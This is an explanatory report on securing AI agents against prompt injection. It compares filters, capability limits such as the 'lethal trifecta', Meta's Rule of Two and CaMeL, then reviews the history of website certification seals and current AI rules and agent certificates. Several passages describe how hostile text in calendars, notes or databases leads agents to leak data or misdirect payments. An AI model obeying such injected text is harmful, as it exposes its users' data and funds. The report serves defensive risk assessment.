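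Some of the overlap between judges is probably because certain actions are hard for any model to recognise as dangerous. Yang could not determine how much, and estimates ranged from 32 to 62 per cent depending on the method. No one in the experiment tried to get past the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9 per cent of dangerous actions in a collection they weren't designed for.

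Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards around two older open models, using attacks that adapted to the defences. Where their measurements were precise enough to tell, more attacks got through the complete stack than they had estimated from testing the safeguards separately. The stack also refused 83 per cent of harmless requests, compared with their estimate of 60 per cent. One safeguard, a model trained to recognise harmful text, cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 74 to 3 per cent but let through 19 per cent of another kind.

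A second layer can still be useful. In the experiments in *Gandalf the Red* (2025), each of three defences caught some attacks that the other two missed. But a buyer should ask for the miss rate and false positive rate of the whole stack, and should prefer a second layer that works differently from the first.

### Taking away one of three powers

Filters reduce the share of attacks that succeed. A company can also reduce the loss from each successful attack by limiting what a hijacked agent can do, and these limits hold however the attacker words the attack.

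Willison's rule concerns a "lethal trifecta" of capabilities: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker might control, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can be tricked into stealing its user's data. Removing any one of them makes that theft impossible, as long as it is really removed. Willison thinks the ability to send information out is usually the easiest to remove without making the agent much less useful.

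OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes an optional setting in which ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so that no live request can carry a user's data to an attacker. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page says the setting disables or limits some useful features. The setting also doesn't keep hostile instructions out of what ChatGPT reads, so an attacker could still make an answer wrong.

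It is hard for developers to find every route by which data can leave a product. Willison has collected cases in which researchers got data out of products, including Microsoft's Copilot Cowork and Anthropic's Claude Cowork, whose developers thought they had blocked the routes out. Developers can block a route completely once they know about it, but they can't do the same with the wordings that get past a filter.

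The trifecta covers only theft of data. An agent might also delete files or make a payment. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea by saying that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta's example is an email assistant. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, run it where it has no access to anything sensitive, or have a person check each draft before it goes to an untrusted recipient.

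Meta originally labelled any combination of two properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. One of Meta's researchers replied that the second property covers access to any sensitive system as well as private data, so an agent without it can only change things where doing so is harmless. Meta still replaced "safe" with "lower risk". The rule works if the developer classifies every system correctly, but deciding which systems are "sensitive" takes a lot of judgement.

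Human approval is the weakest part of the rule. Meta itself warns about users who confirm without reading, and most of the testers Anthropic hired approved a dangerous command. An agent with all three properties is not much safer when a tired user approves its actions than when no one does.

### Six ways to build a narrower agent

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so they describe six designs for agents that do less.

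| Design | What it guarantees | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Outside text never reaches the model | The agent can't handle requests the developer didn't foresee | A user can still trigger any action on the list |
| Plan, then execute: the model fixes its steps before reading anything | Outside text can't add a step | The agent can't change its plan after learning something new | Outside text can change details, such as the body of an email |
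| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | One document can't affect how the agent treats the others | The task must split into separate documents | A hostile document can get itself wrongly classified |
| Dual model: one model has tools, and another without tools reads outside text | The model with tools never reads outside text | The model with tools has to plan without seeing the content | The reading model may return a false address or amount |
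| Code, then execute: the model writes a program before any outside text arrives | Outside text can't add steps to the program | The model must be good at writing programs | Outside text can still change the content of a message |
| Context minimisation: software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | The prompt can't dictate the wording of the answer | The model loses details it may need | The prompt still influences what the agent looks up |

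These guarantees don't rule out every prompt injection. If a user asks a plan-then-execute agent to email today's schedule to the boss, a hostile calendar entry can't make the agent email anyone else, but it can still change what the email says.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, combines the dual model and the written program with checks on where each piece of data came from. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send Bob a document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

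1. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns the address and the name.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every value with its source. The address came from the notes, so the software treats it as untrusted.
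4. Before sending, the software checks a policy. If the policy allows email only to trusted addresses and this one isn't trusted, the software asks the user.

An attacker who tampered with the notes could replace Bob's address with their own. With only the dual model, which Willison proposed in 2023, the document would go to the attacker. CaMeL's labels let the software stop the document from being sent. But the guarantee depends on a policy that somebody has to write and keep up to date. If the policy is too strict, users will get too many requests for approval.

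CaMeL can make an agent much less useful. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it on 15 open models, most of them small. Attacks succeeded in 16.66 per cent of cases without a defence and 0.14 per cent (20 of 13,935) with CaMeL. But the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed fell from 59.4 to 24.9 per cent, and the amount of text the models processed more than tripled. Small models often couldn't write a program that ran, and one failed in 68 per cent of cases.

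Xu and colleagues propose CapLite, an alternative that needs less computing. Ordinary software allows an action only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other critical detail. CapLite was tested on the same number of cases and no attack succeeded. It used less computing than even an undefended agent. But it completed only 28.1 per cent of ordinary tasks, and it doesn't control the text of the messages an agent writes.

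Better models lose less of their usefulness under the defence. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 lost much less than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the agent had committed to a program before seeing the data, and then found that the task needed another step.

They also found a gap in the guarantee. In one test, three agents worked together and each used CaMeL, but a hostile database entry still made them send job applicants' details to an outsider. The agents had not passed on the labels attached to untrusted data, so the last agent mistook the data for its user's instructions. Such attacks succeeded in only 0.2 per cent of cases on average, and none succeeded once the researchers made the agents pass the labels on. A company that connects several agents can't assume that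 the whole system is safe just because each agent is.

Whether CaMeL is worth using depends on how much a successful attack costs the company. In a small comparison in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), an agent using CaMeL completed 27.5 per cent of its tasks, and 2.5 per cent of attacks succeeded. With a filter called PromptArmor, it completed 90 per cent of its tasks, and 7.5 per cent of attacks succeeded. At these rates, if a company gave the agent 100,000 tasks a year, each worth $1, and faced 1,000 attacks, choosing CaMeL over PromptArmor would prevent 50 more successful attacks but leave 62,500 more tasks uncompleted. CaMeL would be the better choice only if each successful attack cost the company more than $1,250 ($62,500 / 50).

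That threshold is rough. All the percentages in the comparison are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so the two success rates may reflect one successful attack and three. An attacker who adapted would probably do better against the filter, while CaMeL's guarantee would hold. That would lower the threshold, and a stronger model that lost fewer tasks would lower it further.

### A filter as an alarm

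When a filter blocks an attack, the company using it also learns that somebody is attacking. If the company acts on this, the filter can be far more useful than its success rate suggests.

A filter that stops 99 per cent of attempts hardly helps against the earlier attacker, who has 500 tries at the merger plans, if the company ignores the blocked attempts. If the company cuts the attacker off after three blocked attempts, the chance that one gets through first is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. The expected loss falls from almost $5 million to about $150,000. Anthropic uses a similar rule in auto mode, which goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

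The calculation assumes that the company can tell when the attempts come from the same person. An attacker can send each one from a new address, or practise on their own copy of the product, where the company won't see the failures. A developer that runs the model for all its customers is better placed to spot new attacks, although the first victims of each one still lose their data. Willison likes OpenAI's efforts to detect new attacks across its whole user base and block them quickly, because a successful method should then work only briefly.

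Somebody also has to respond to alarms, and a filter can block the response. In a few of Rehberger's tests, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but Willison reports that auto mode blocked the command. A company should therefore be able to shut an agent down without going through the filter. Rehberger advises running unattended agents in an isolated environment, restricting their network access, keeping passwords and keys out of their reach, and monitoring them.

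### Deciding for three agents

A deployer can put these considerations in order:

1. Assume that an attack succeeds. Write down the usual loss and the worst loss, given everything the agent can do.
2. Remove every power the job doesn't need, and have ordinary software limit the rest.
3. Estimate the expected loss that remains, using adaptive tests of the complete set of defences.
4. Ask whether one determined attacker could cause a loss the company can't accept. If so, go back to step 2 or don't use the agent.
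5. Buy a filter if it saves more than it costs, and give somebody the job of responding to its alarms.
6. Repeat the calculation before giving the agent any new power.

Deployers should remove powers from an agent before adding a filter, because a filter makes a powerful agent look safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts and keep its tasks within permitted bounds.

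Suppose a furniture shop's public chatbot answers questions about products and opening hours, and has no access to customers' data. The worst likely result of an attack is an embarrassing screenshot. If 5,000 people a year try to make it say something silly, 20 per cent succeed and each success costs the shop $20, the expected loss is $20,000 a year. A filter that cuts the success rate to 1 per cent saves $19,000 of that, so a cheap one is worth buying if it doesn't turn away many real customers. Willison calls blocking 99 per cent of attacks a failing grade, but it is good enough here. If the shop later lets the chatbot cancel orders, ordinary software should make each customer log in and limit the chatbot to that customer's orders. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend this for a similar chatbot, and it works even if a customer takes complete control of the conversation.

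An email agent that reads incoming mail, searches old messages and sends replies has all three of Meta's properties, and anyone can send it an attack. One leaked message could be worth millions to the right attacker, so the company shouldn't rely on a filter, even a very good one. The agent can summarise mail without approval if it can't load anything from the internet or send anything out while doing so. It can also write to colleagues on a fixed list enforced by software, though an attacker might still use it to mislead them. A list doesn't help with replies to outsiders, because the recipient may be the attacker, so a person should read those drafts. The company should keep approvals rare enough that people do read them. If employees have to approve hundreds of drafts a day, the agent should not have access to old messages when it answers strangers. A filter is still useful as an extra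 layer of defence and as an alarm.

For the payments agent whose hijacking cost $20,000 a time, restricting payments with ordinary software is a better first step than improving the filter. The software can allow payments only to suppliers' accounts that a person has already checked, and limit each payment to $500. It also needs a daily limit, because forty payments of $500 cost as much as one of $20,000. If the daily limit is also $500 and somebody checks the accounts every day, a successful attack costs at most $500 on the day it happens, and the expected loss with the 1 per cent filter goes back to about $50,000 a year. CapLite's rule would help when the user's request names the supplier and the amount. If the user just asks the agent to pay an invoice, those details come from a document an attacker may have written, so a person should compare them with the original order. For larger payments,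 the agent can prepare the transfer and an employee can release it after calling the supplier on a known number. Raising the limits to $10,000 later would increase the possible loss twentyfold and cancel the filter's benefit, so the company should do the calculation before making that change.

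## What happened when partial protections were certified before?

Most companies can't test a filter properly themselves, so many will look for a certificate from somebody who has. Websites, shops and software companies have displayed security and privacy certificates since the 1990s. Some certificates set a useful minimum standard, but others went to websites that the certifier had hardly checked.

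### Why a dubious website wants a seal

In the 2000s TRUSTe was the best-known certifier of websites' privacy practices, and its customers displayed its seal on their registration and checkout pages. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) asked whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it.

Edelman judged about half a million of the most popular websites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. Its software gave each web form a separate email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed programs from each site on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware. He treated sites that failed these tests as untrustworthy.

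| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A seal should increase a visitor's trust only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy),

which means that trustworthy sites must be more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17 per cent of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38 per cent of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal.

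Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which an offer attracts mainly the people it suits least. Suppose a seal costs $5,000 a year. A famous shop might earn only $2,000 more by showing it, because customers already trust the shop. An unknown site that sells its visitors' email addresses might earn $20,000 more. If both can pass the review, only the unknown site has a reason to buy the seal. A certifier can prevent this by banning the sale of addresses and checking that sites comply, because the unknown site would then have to give up its main income to qualify.

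TRUSTe did little checking and relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. It revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints between January 2003 and the time of the study, and concluded that none required a site to change anything. Edelman (2006) pointed out that certifiers earned fees only from applicants they certified. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, later accused TRUSTe of skipping annual reviews it had promised. The company settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

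TRUSTe disputed an early version of the study, arguing that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes judged sites too harshly. It also said that two of the four sites Edelman had named were no longer in its programme, and that a third had been on its customer list by mistake. The objection to SiteAdvisor has some merit, since TRUSTe's rules set no limit on how much email a site could send. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But a harsh test would also have counted against sites without the seal, and the difference between the two groups remained when he compared only sites that offered downloads or email sign-up forms.

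The problem seems to have grown. About 1.8 per cent of the sites TRUSTe listed in January 2000 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of those it listed in January 2006. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, and later members benefited from it. But he had to judge every site by its recent behaviour, so the trend depends on sites not having changed in the meantime.

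### Twelve flaws in a test shop

TRUSTe certified privacy practices. Other companies sold seals to show that they had scanned a website for security flaws. *Clubbing Seals* (Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, 2014) examined ten of these companies and found 8,302 websites using their seals.

The researchers built an online shop with 12 deliberate flaws and obtained scans from eight of the companies. The best scan found five of the 11 flaws it could have been expected to find, two found nothing, and only four found a textbook case of SQL injection. This was partly a limit of the technology, since three popular commercial scanners also found only five or six of 11. But a seal company also has a reason to make its scan less sensitive, because a false alarm could remove the seal from a paying customer's site.

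Before building the shop, the researchers had asked 1,000 websites with seals for permission to attack them, and nine agreed. They spent no more than eight hours on each and found serious flaws in seven. Four of the nine were shops, and at three of those the researchers could order goods or services at any price they liked. The nine sites that volunteered may not be typical, and the researchers didn't attack any sites without seals for comparison.

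They compared 2,238 sites with seals to the same number of similar sites without them, looking for nine signs of good or bad security practice. Only three of the nine differed by more than chance would explain, and two of those favoured the sites without seals. Unlike TRUSTe's customers, the companies with seals seem to have been about as careful as similar companies without them.

Seals could also help attackers. Most of the companies hid a customer's seal if a scan found a flaw and the owner didn't fix it within a few days. A shopper would hardly notice a missing seal, but an attacker who checked the same sites every day could learn which ones had probably just failed a scan. Over two months, Van Goethem and colleagues saw seals disappear or reappear on 333 sites. On another 189, the seal was invisible throughout, though some of those owners may have stopped paying.

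A seal company therefore alerts attackers if it hides the seal, but if it leaves the seal up, the seal no longer means that the site passed. Van Goethem and colleagues saw no solution except for owners to repair flaws before the deadline. Companies that withdrew a seal immediately gave their customers no time to do this, though they might have seemed the strictest.

Poor seals don't prove that shoppers were overconfident. Van Goethem and colleagues cite some studies in which seals made people more willing to buy and others in which they had no effect. Many of the seal companies advertised customers' claims that sales had risen by 5 to 20 per cent, but these claims are weak evidence because the companies chose satisfied customers to quote.

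### A ribbon for failing

ControlScan sold seals to online shops from about 2005. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2010), the company withheld its "Verified Secure" seal, which showed a padlock, from any site with a serious flaw and gave it a "Registered Member" seal with a prize ribbon instead. The site could keep the ribbon indefinitely, and ControlScan did nothing to find out whether the owner was working on the flaw.

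ControlScan's privacy seals were no better. The complaint alleged that a site could get "Privacy Protected" just by posting a privacy policy, and "Privacy Reviewed" without one. Shoppers who clicked on some of the seals read, "You can shop in confidence knowing your personal information is safe". Every seal also displayed the current date, although ControlScan scanned some sites only weekly and never rechecked others.

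The settlements that the FTC (2010) announced required ControlScan to tell its customers to take the seals down and barred it from misrepresenting its checks again. Its founder gave up $102,000. The FTC suspended a $750,000 judgment against ControlScan because the company could not pay. Neither the company nor its founder admitted breaking the law by settling.

A weekly scan would have been of some use to a shop owner who acted on the results. An accurate label might have read "scanned on Monday for common flaws", but seals with that label would probably have sold less well.

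### What could a card-compliant company claim?

In the pop-up for its ribbon, ControlScan also told shoppers that the site was working towards the payment-card industry's security standard, which applies to businesses that handle card data. The major card brands formed the PCI Security Standards Council to manage the standard.

The PCI Security Standards Council (2008) announced that, from 30 June that year, companies could meet its requirement to protect public web applications either by reviewing an application for flaws or by putting a web application firewall (WAF) in front of it. A WAF leaves flaws in place, whereas a review lets programmers find and repair them.

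The PCI Security Standards Council knew that application reviews and web application firewalls (WAFs) were not equivalent. Its *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008) called using both the ideal, but accepted that many companies might find this too expensive or complicated. It added that a WAF "does not eliminate the need for a secure software development process", which the standard required separately. SC Magazine's *Good web application security requires multiple approaches* reported that, before the council clarified the requirement, confusion about it had led some in the security industry to boast that a WAF was the best way to comply.

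The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) kept the choice, but only until 31 March 2025. After that, every company covered by the requirement needed an automated defence such as a WAF. The table shows what a company could truthfully claim from meeting this one requirement.

| Rule | What it accepted | What the company could claim |
|---|---|---|
| From June 2008 | A review for flaws, or a WAF | "We have checked for common flaws, or we filter for attacks" |
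| 2024 version, until 31 March 2025 | A specialist review at least once a year with every flaw corrected, or an automated defence | "We have fixed every flaw our last review found, or we filter for attacks" |
| 2024 version, after 31 March 2025 | An automated defence that blocks attacks or raises an alert for immediate investigation | "We run an up-to-date system that blocks attacks or alerts our staff" |

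Under the first two rules, a customer who knew only that a company was compliant could not tell whether it had repaired its flaws or put a filter in front of them. The current rule removes that ambiguity and no longer treats a WAF as a substitute for a review. But it drops the option under which a company had to correct every flaw the review found. Other parts of the standard still require repairs, such as installing patches for critical vulnerabilities within a month of their release.

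An assessor checks compliance with the current requirement by examining the system's settings and logs and interviewing staff. The requirement doesn't include a miss rate, so a company could pass whether its WAF misses half of all attacks or one in a thousand. The stated objective is that applications are "protected in real time against malicious attacks", but a system that only raises alerts can qualify if somebody investigates them immediately.

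It is unclear whether the old choice delayed repairs, since WhiteHat's survey of WAF owners could not separate cause from effect.

### Antivirus awards

Antivirus certificates are based on measured results, so they are more informative than a check that a filter is switched on. For many years, Virus Bulletin, a British testing organisation, gave its VB100 award to products that detected every virus on a list of those known to be circulating and raised no false alarms on a set of clean files. Antivirus companies had access to the list, so the award showed that a product had kept up with known viruses. This was a sensible minimum, but the test was static and gave little indication of how a product would handle new malware.

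Laboratories often charge the companies whose products they test. This can affect which results the public sees, even when each result is accurate. Suppose a mediocre product has a 30 per cent chance of passing any one laboratory's test. If its maker pays four laboratories and advertises only the passes, it has about a 76 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of having at least one certificate to show. The certificate would be genuine, but buyers would also need to know about the failures.

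Companies that know about a test in advance can also prepare for it. In 2015 three testing organisations, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin, withdrew that year's awards from the Chinese company Qihoo 360. They said it had submitted products with a detection engine from another company, Bitdefender, switched on, while the versions most of its users installed had that engine off by default. The test results therefore did not show how well most users were protected.

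Antivirus companies and testers founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) in 2008 to make testing fairer. Under its standard, a laboratory notifies companies of a planned public test, discloses conflicts of interest and lets the companies comment. A company that has notice can point out that the laboratory has set up its product wrongly, but it also has time to prepare for the test. A laboratory can limit this preparation by keeping the malware samples secret when it announces its methods, and by obtaining the product as a customer would. When AMTSO confirms that a test followed its standard, it vouches for the procedure, not for any product's protection.

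Even a fair test may not predict how well the software works at home, where Montreal's volunteers got less protection than laboratory results suggested.

### "All weapons" and "any website"

Evolv sells scanners that use AI to look for weapons on people as they walk through, and more than 800 US schools have them. In November 2024 the FTC accused the company of falsely advertising that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless objects and cut labour costs by 70 per cent compared with metal detectors.

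The complaint described a school where a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that somebody then used to stab a student. Staff made the scanner more sensitive, and its false alarm rate rose to 50 per cent. The advertising had left out this trade-off between missed weapons and false alarms, which is usual for a filter. The labour claim was potentially more dangerous, because a school that believed it might have dismissed the guards who could have caught what the scanner missed.

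A second charge concerned a test that Evolv promoted as the work of a "fully independent third party". According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped to design the test and worked with the testers to remove negative findings from their report. Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* describes another test, at a football stadium in 2021, in which the scanners missed two small handguns and detected knives only 58 per cent of the time.

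Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars the company from making claims about its products' performance or test results without competent and reliable evidence. It also let some schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Schools that had first tried the scanners for at least 30 days did not qualify, and neither did some larger and repeat buyers. Ferguson explains that the law the FTC used allows only orders about future conduct, so the schools did not get back what they had already paid.

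The scanners may still be useful. Evolv said it was pleased that the FTC had not challenged the technology's "fundamental effectiveness", according to PYMNTS, a financial news site. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that some schools had problems with the scanners while others considered them a deterrent. A deterrent can be worth having even if it misses many knives, as long as the school knows that it misses them.

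In January 2025, the FTC announced a case against accessiBe that involved an equally sweeping claim, about accessibility rather than security. accessiBe said its AI tool could make any website comply with the main international guidelines on access for people with disabilities. The FTC alleged that the tool failed to fix basic parts of some sites, such as menus, headings and images, and that accessiBe had presented paid reviews as independent. The company agreed to pay $1 million and to stop claiming without evidence that its automated products could make any website compliant.

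A company can make exaggerated claims for years before a regulator acts. ControlScan had been selling seals for more than four years when it settled, and the schools that were allowed to cancel their Evolv contracts had signed them at least 16 months before Evolv settled.

### When certification helped

Some certifiers did better. BBBOnLine, a rival to TRUSTe, evaluated applicants in detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of the 287 sites with its privacy seal (1 per cent) were untrustworthy by Edelman's measure. At the rate for other sites, about seven would have been, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7 per cent of the time. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, especially as one of Edelman's estimates for sites with forms or downloads points the other way.

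Certification can also help the company that seeks it, regardless of how customers interpret the seal. The seal companies told website owners what each flaw they found was and where it was. An owner who fixed five flaws out of 11 had a safer site. Some of the seals that Van Goethem and colleagues saw reappear probably belonged to owners who had made repairs. The card standard's one-month deadline for critical patches could likewise lead some companies to install them sooner than they otherwise would.

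In these cases the certifier checked something specific, and an applicant could fail. BBBOnLine looked into complaints, and VB100 required a product to detect every virus on a particular list. Buyers could be misled when a certifier promised much more than it had checked. ControlScan told them "your personal information is safe" after checking little more than a company's address, ownership and domain registration. Buyers could also be misled when failure had no visible consequence. TRUSTe revoked certification only twice in ten years, so dubious sites had little to fear. The laboratories that withdrew Qihoo 360's awards made their remaining awards more believable.

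A narrow, accurate certificate can still mislead buyers who read too much into it. TRUSTe could reasonably say it never promised to limit junk mail, but few visitors would have known that from the seal. Certifiers therefore need to state the limits of their checks where buyers will see them, not only in the programme's rules.

Being strict may also hurt a certifier's business. When Edelman studied BBBOnLine, it had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants. The programme later stopped accepting new applicants. Edelman thought regulators could change certifiers' incentives by publishing complaints about approved sites or by making certifiers liable for careless approvals. At the time, TRUSTe's terms prohibited visitors from relying on its certificates.

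## What should AI rules and certificates require?

Most current AI rules require companies to have "appropriate" protection against attacks, and none of the main ones limits how often attacks may succeed. Some private certificates for AI agents involve regular attack tests, but buyers can't tell from the certificate alone what the testers tried or how often they succeeded.

### What European law asks for

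Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. The recruiter's CV-screening model would count, because the Act lists hiring among the high-risk uses, but an ordinary email assistant usually wouldn't. High-risk systems must have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" (European Commission, *Article 15*). They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance.

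Article 15 requires only technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", although the preceding sentence makes the duty to resist third parties sound absolute. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", against inputs designed to make a model err. That wording is probably broad enough to cover prompt injection, which Article 15 doesn't name.

The EU AI Act requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions. Under Article 13, on information for deployers, they must also state the level of robustness and cybersecurity they have tested, but the Act doesn't specify a unit. One provider could report an attack success rate per attempt and another a rate per scenario. Article 15 leaves measurement to benchmarks and requires the Commission to "encourage" their development.

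*Article 15*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, separates evidence of compliance that an inspector can check with a yes or no from evidence that takes judgement. Whether a provider has recorded a robustness test is a yes-or-no item, while deciding whether the testing was thorough, or whether the protections are "strong and appropriate", takes judgement. A busy inspector may be tempted to check only the yes-or-no items, which a provider can satisfy with a static test that proves little.

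A vague word like "appropriate" lets a regulator expect more from a bank than from a furniture shop, and more each year as defences improve, without a new law. But nobody can enforce the word without some definition of what it requires. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for what counts as appropriate and state-of-the-art mitigation, with stricter controls for greater risks.

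Companies have time to wait for an answer. *Article 15* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models come under a different part of the Act and can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to use mitigations that are appropriate and sufficiently robust against attacks such as jailbreaking, and to report serious incidents. The code is more detailed than Article 15, but it doesn't set a common limit either, because each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

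### "Shall" and "should"

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, is closer to a checklist of requirements and recommendations. It requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". No current agent could meet that requirement if it were read literally. But operators may consider cost and their own tolerance for risk when they choose controls, and the standard warns that "a higher level of risk will remain" whatever they choose. In practice, the requirement probably means little more than that controls should be appropriate.

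Two other requirements are more useful because an auditor can check them. First, an AI system's permissions on other systems must be "only provided as required for functionality". Second, a developer that finds a threat it can't resolve must tell the company operating the system, which must tell its users. Prompt injection is such a threat, so a developer that follows the standard must disclose the remaining risk.

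The testing provisions are weaker. They require developers to test a system before releasing it, but only recommend ("should") that they use independent testers and repeat the security tests after a major update. A developer could therefore comply without letting an outsider attack its product.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI gives testers and regulators common names for attacks and describes the limits of known defences, but it isn't a rule. ETSI lists an earlier edition among the documents not needed for conformance. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked the public how to secure AI agents. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* describes a proposal to give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, partly to write voluntary standards on resistance to attack.

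### Bills before Congress

The US has no federal law on the robustness of AI models. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

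The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is based on "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. This is a form of the expected-loss calculation limited to very large losses. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage to property. That would include helping someone make a biological weapon, but not emptying one company's mailbox.

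Representative Lori Trahan revised the bill in November, and Hashim and colleagues report that the new version has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would go further by having the government set standards and place its own evaluators inside AI companies. It would also include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

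SAFE could therefore require more than "appropriate" measures, depending on standards that nobody has written yet. Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after it became law. The White House has moved faster on outside checks. One of its bodies, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

The bills also differ on who should test. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on licensed private verifiers. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, defends this choice by arguing that "the tests don't exist yet", so the government would have nothing ready to run. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a similar blueprint, points out that there are only about five frontier developers, and that government testing might be faster and more independent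 than a new private industry. That seems right for five developers, but government testing couldn't work for the thousands of companies that build agents on those developers' models. Private certifiers have started to serve those companies.

### Who certifies an AI agent?

The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents, in 2025. The security executive Lenny Zeltser reviews it in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The scheme covers six areas, including security, safety and reliability, and its controls address prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents. Cabahu's *axigetik*, an advertisement for help with certification, gives the number of requirements as 51.

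An accredited auditor collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the attack tests. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the auditor assesses governance, policies, processes and operational controls. The audit is annual, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

Quarterly tests are an improvement on the website seals of the 2000s, but the vendor has a lot of control over what they cover. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. A vendor could certify an assistant that answers questions and then sell a version that also sends email. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

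The vendor also chooses and pays its auditor, and auditors want repeat business. Sensiba, one of the audit firms, says its clients work with the auditor to "identify gaps" during certification. That can make the agent safer, but an auditor who has helped close a gap may be less willing to report that it is still open.

AIUC is more unusual because it writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies, whose customers paid for their own ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance keeps them honest, because they would have to pay for losses caused by agents they had certified too easily.

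Their argument has merit, since TRUSTe never had to pay anything when a site it had approved misbehaved. But AIUC bears a loss only if the vendor has bought a policy that covers that loss. A buyer could ask whether the vendor is insured against prompt injection, up to what amount, and whether the policy pays the buyer's customers or only the vendor.

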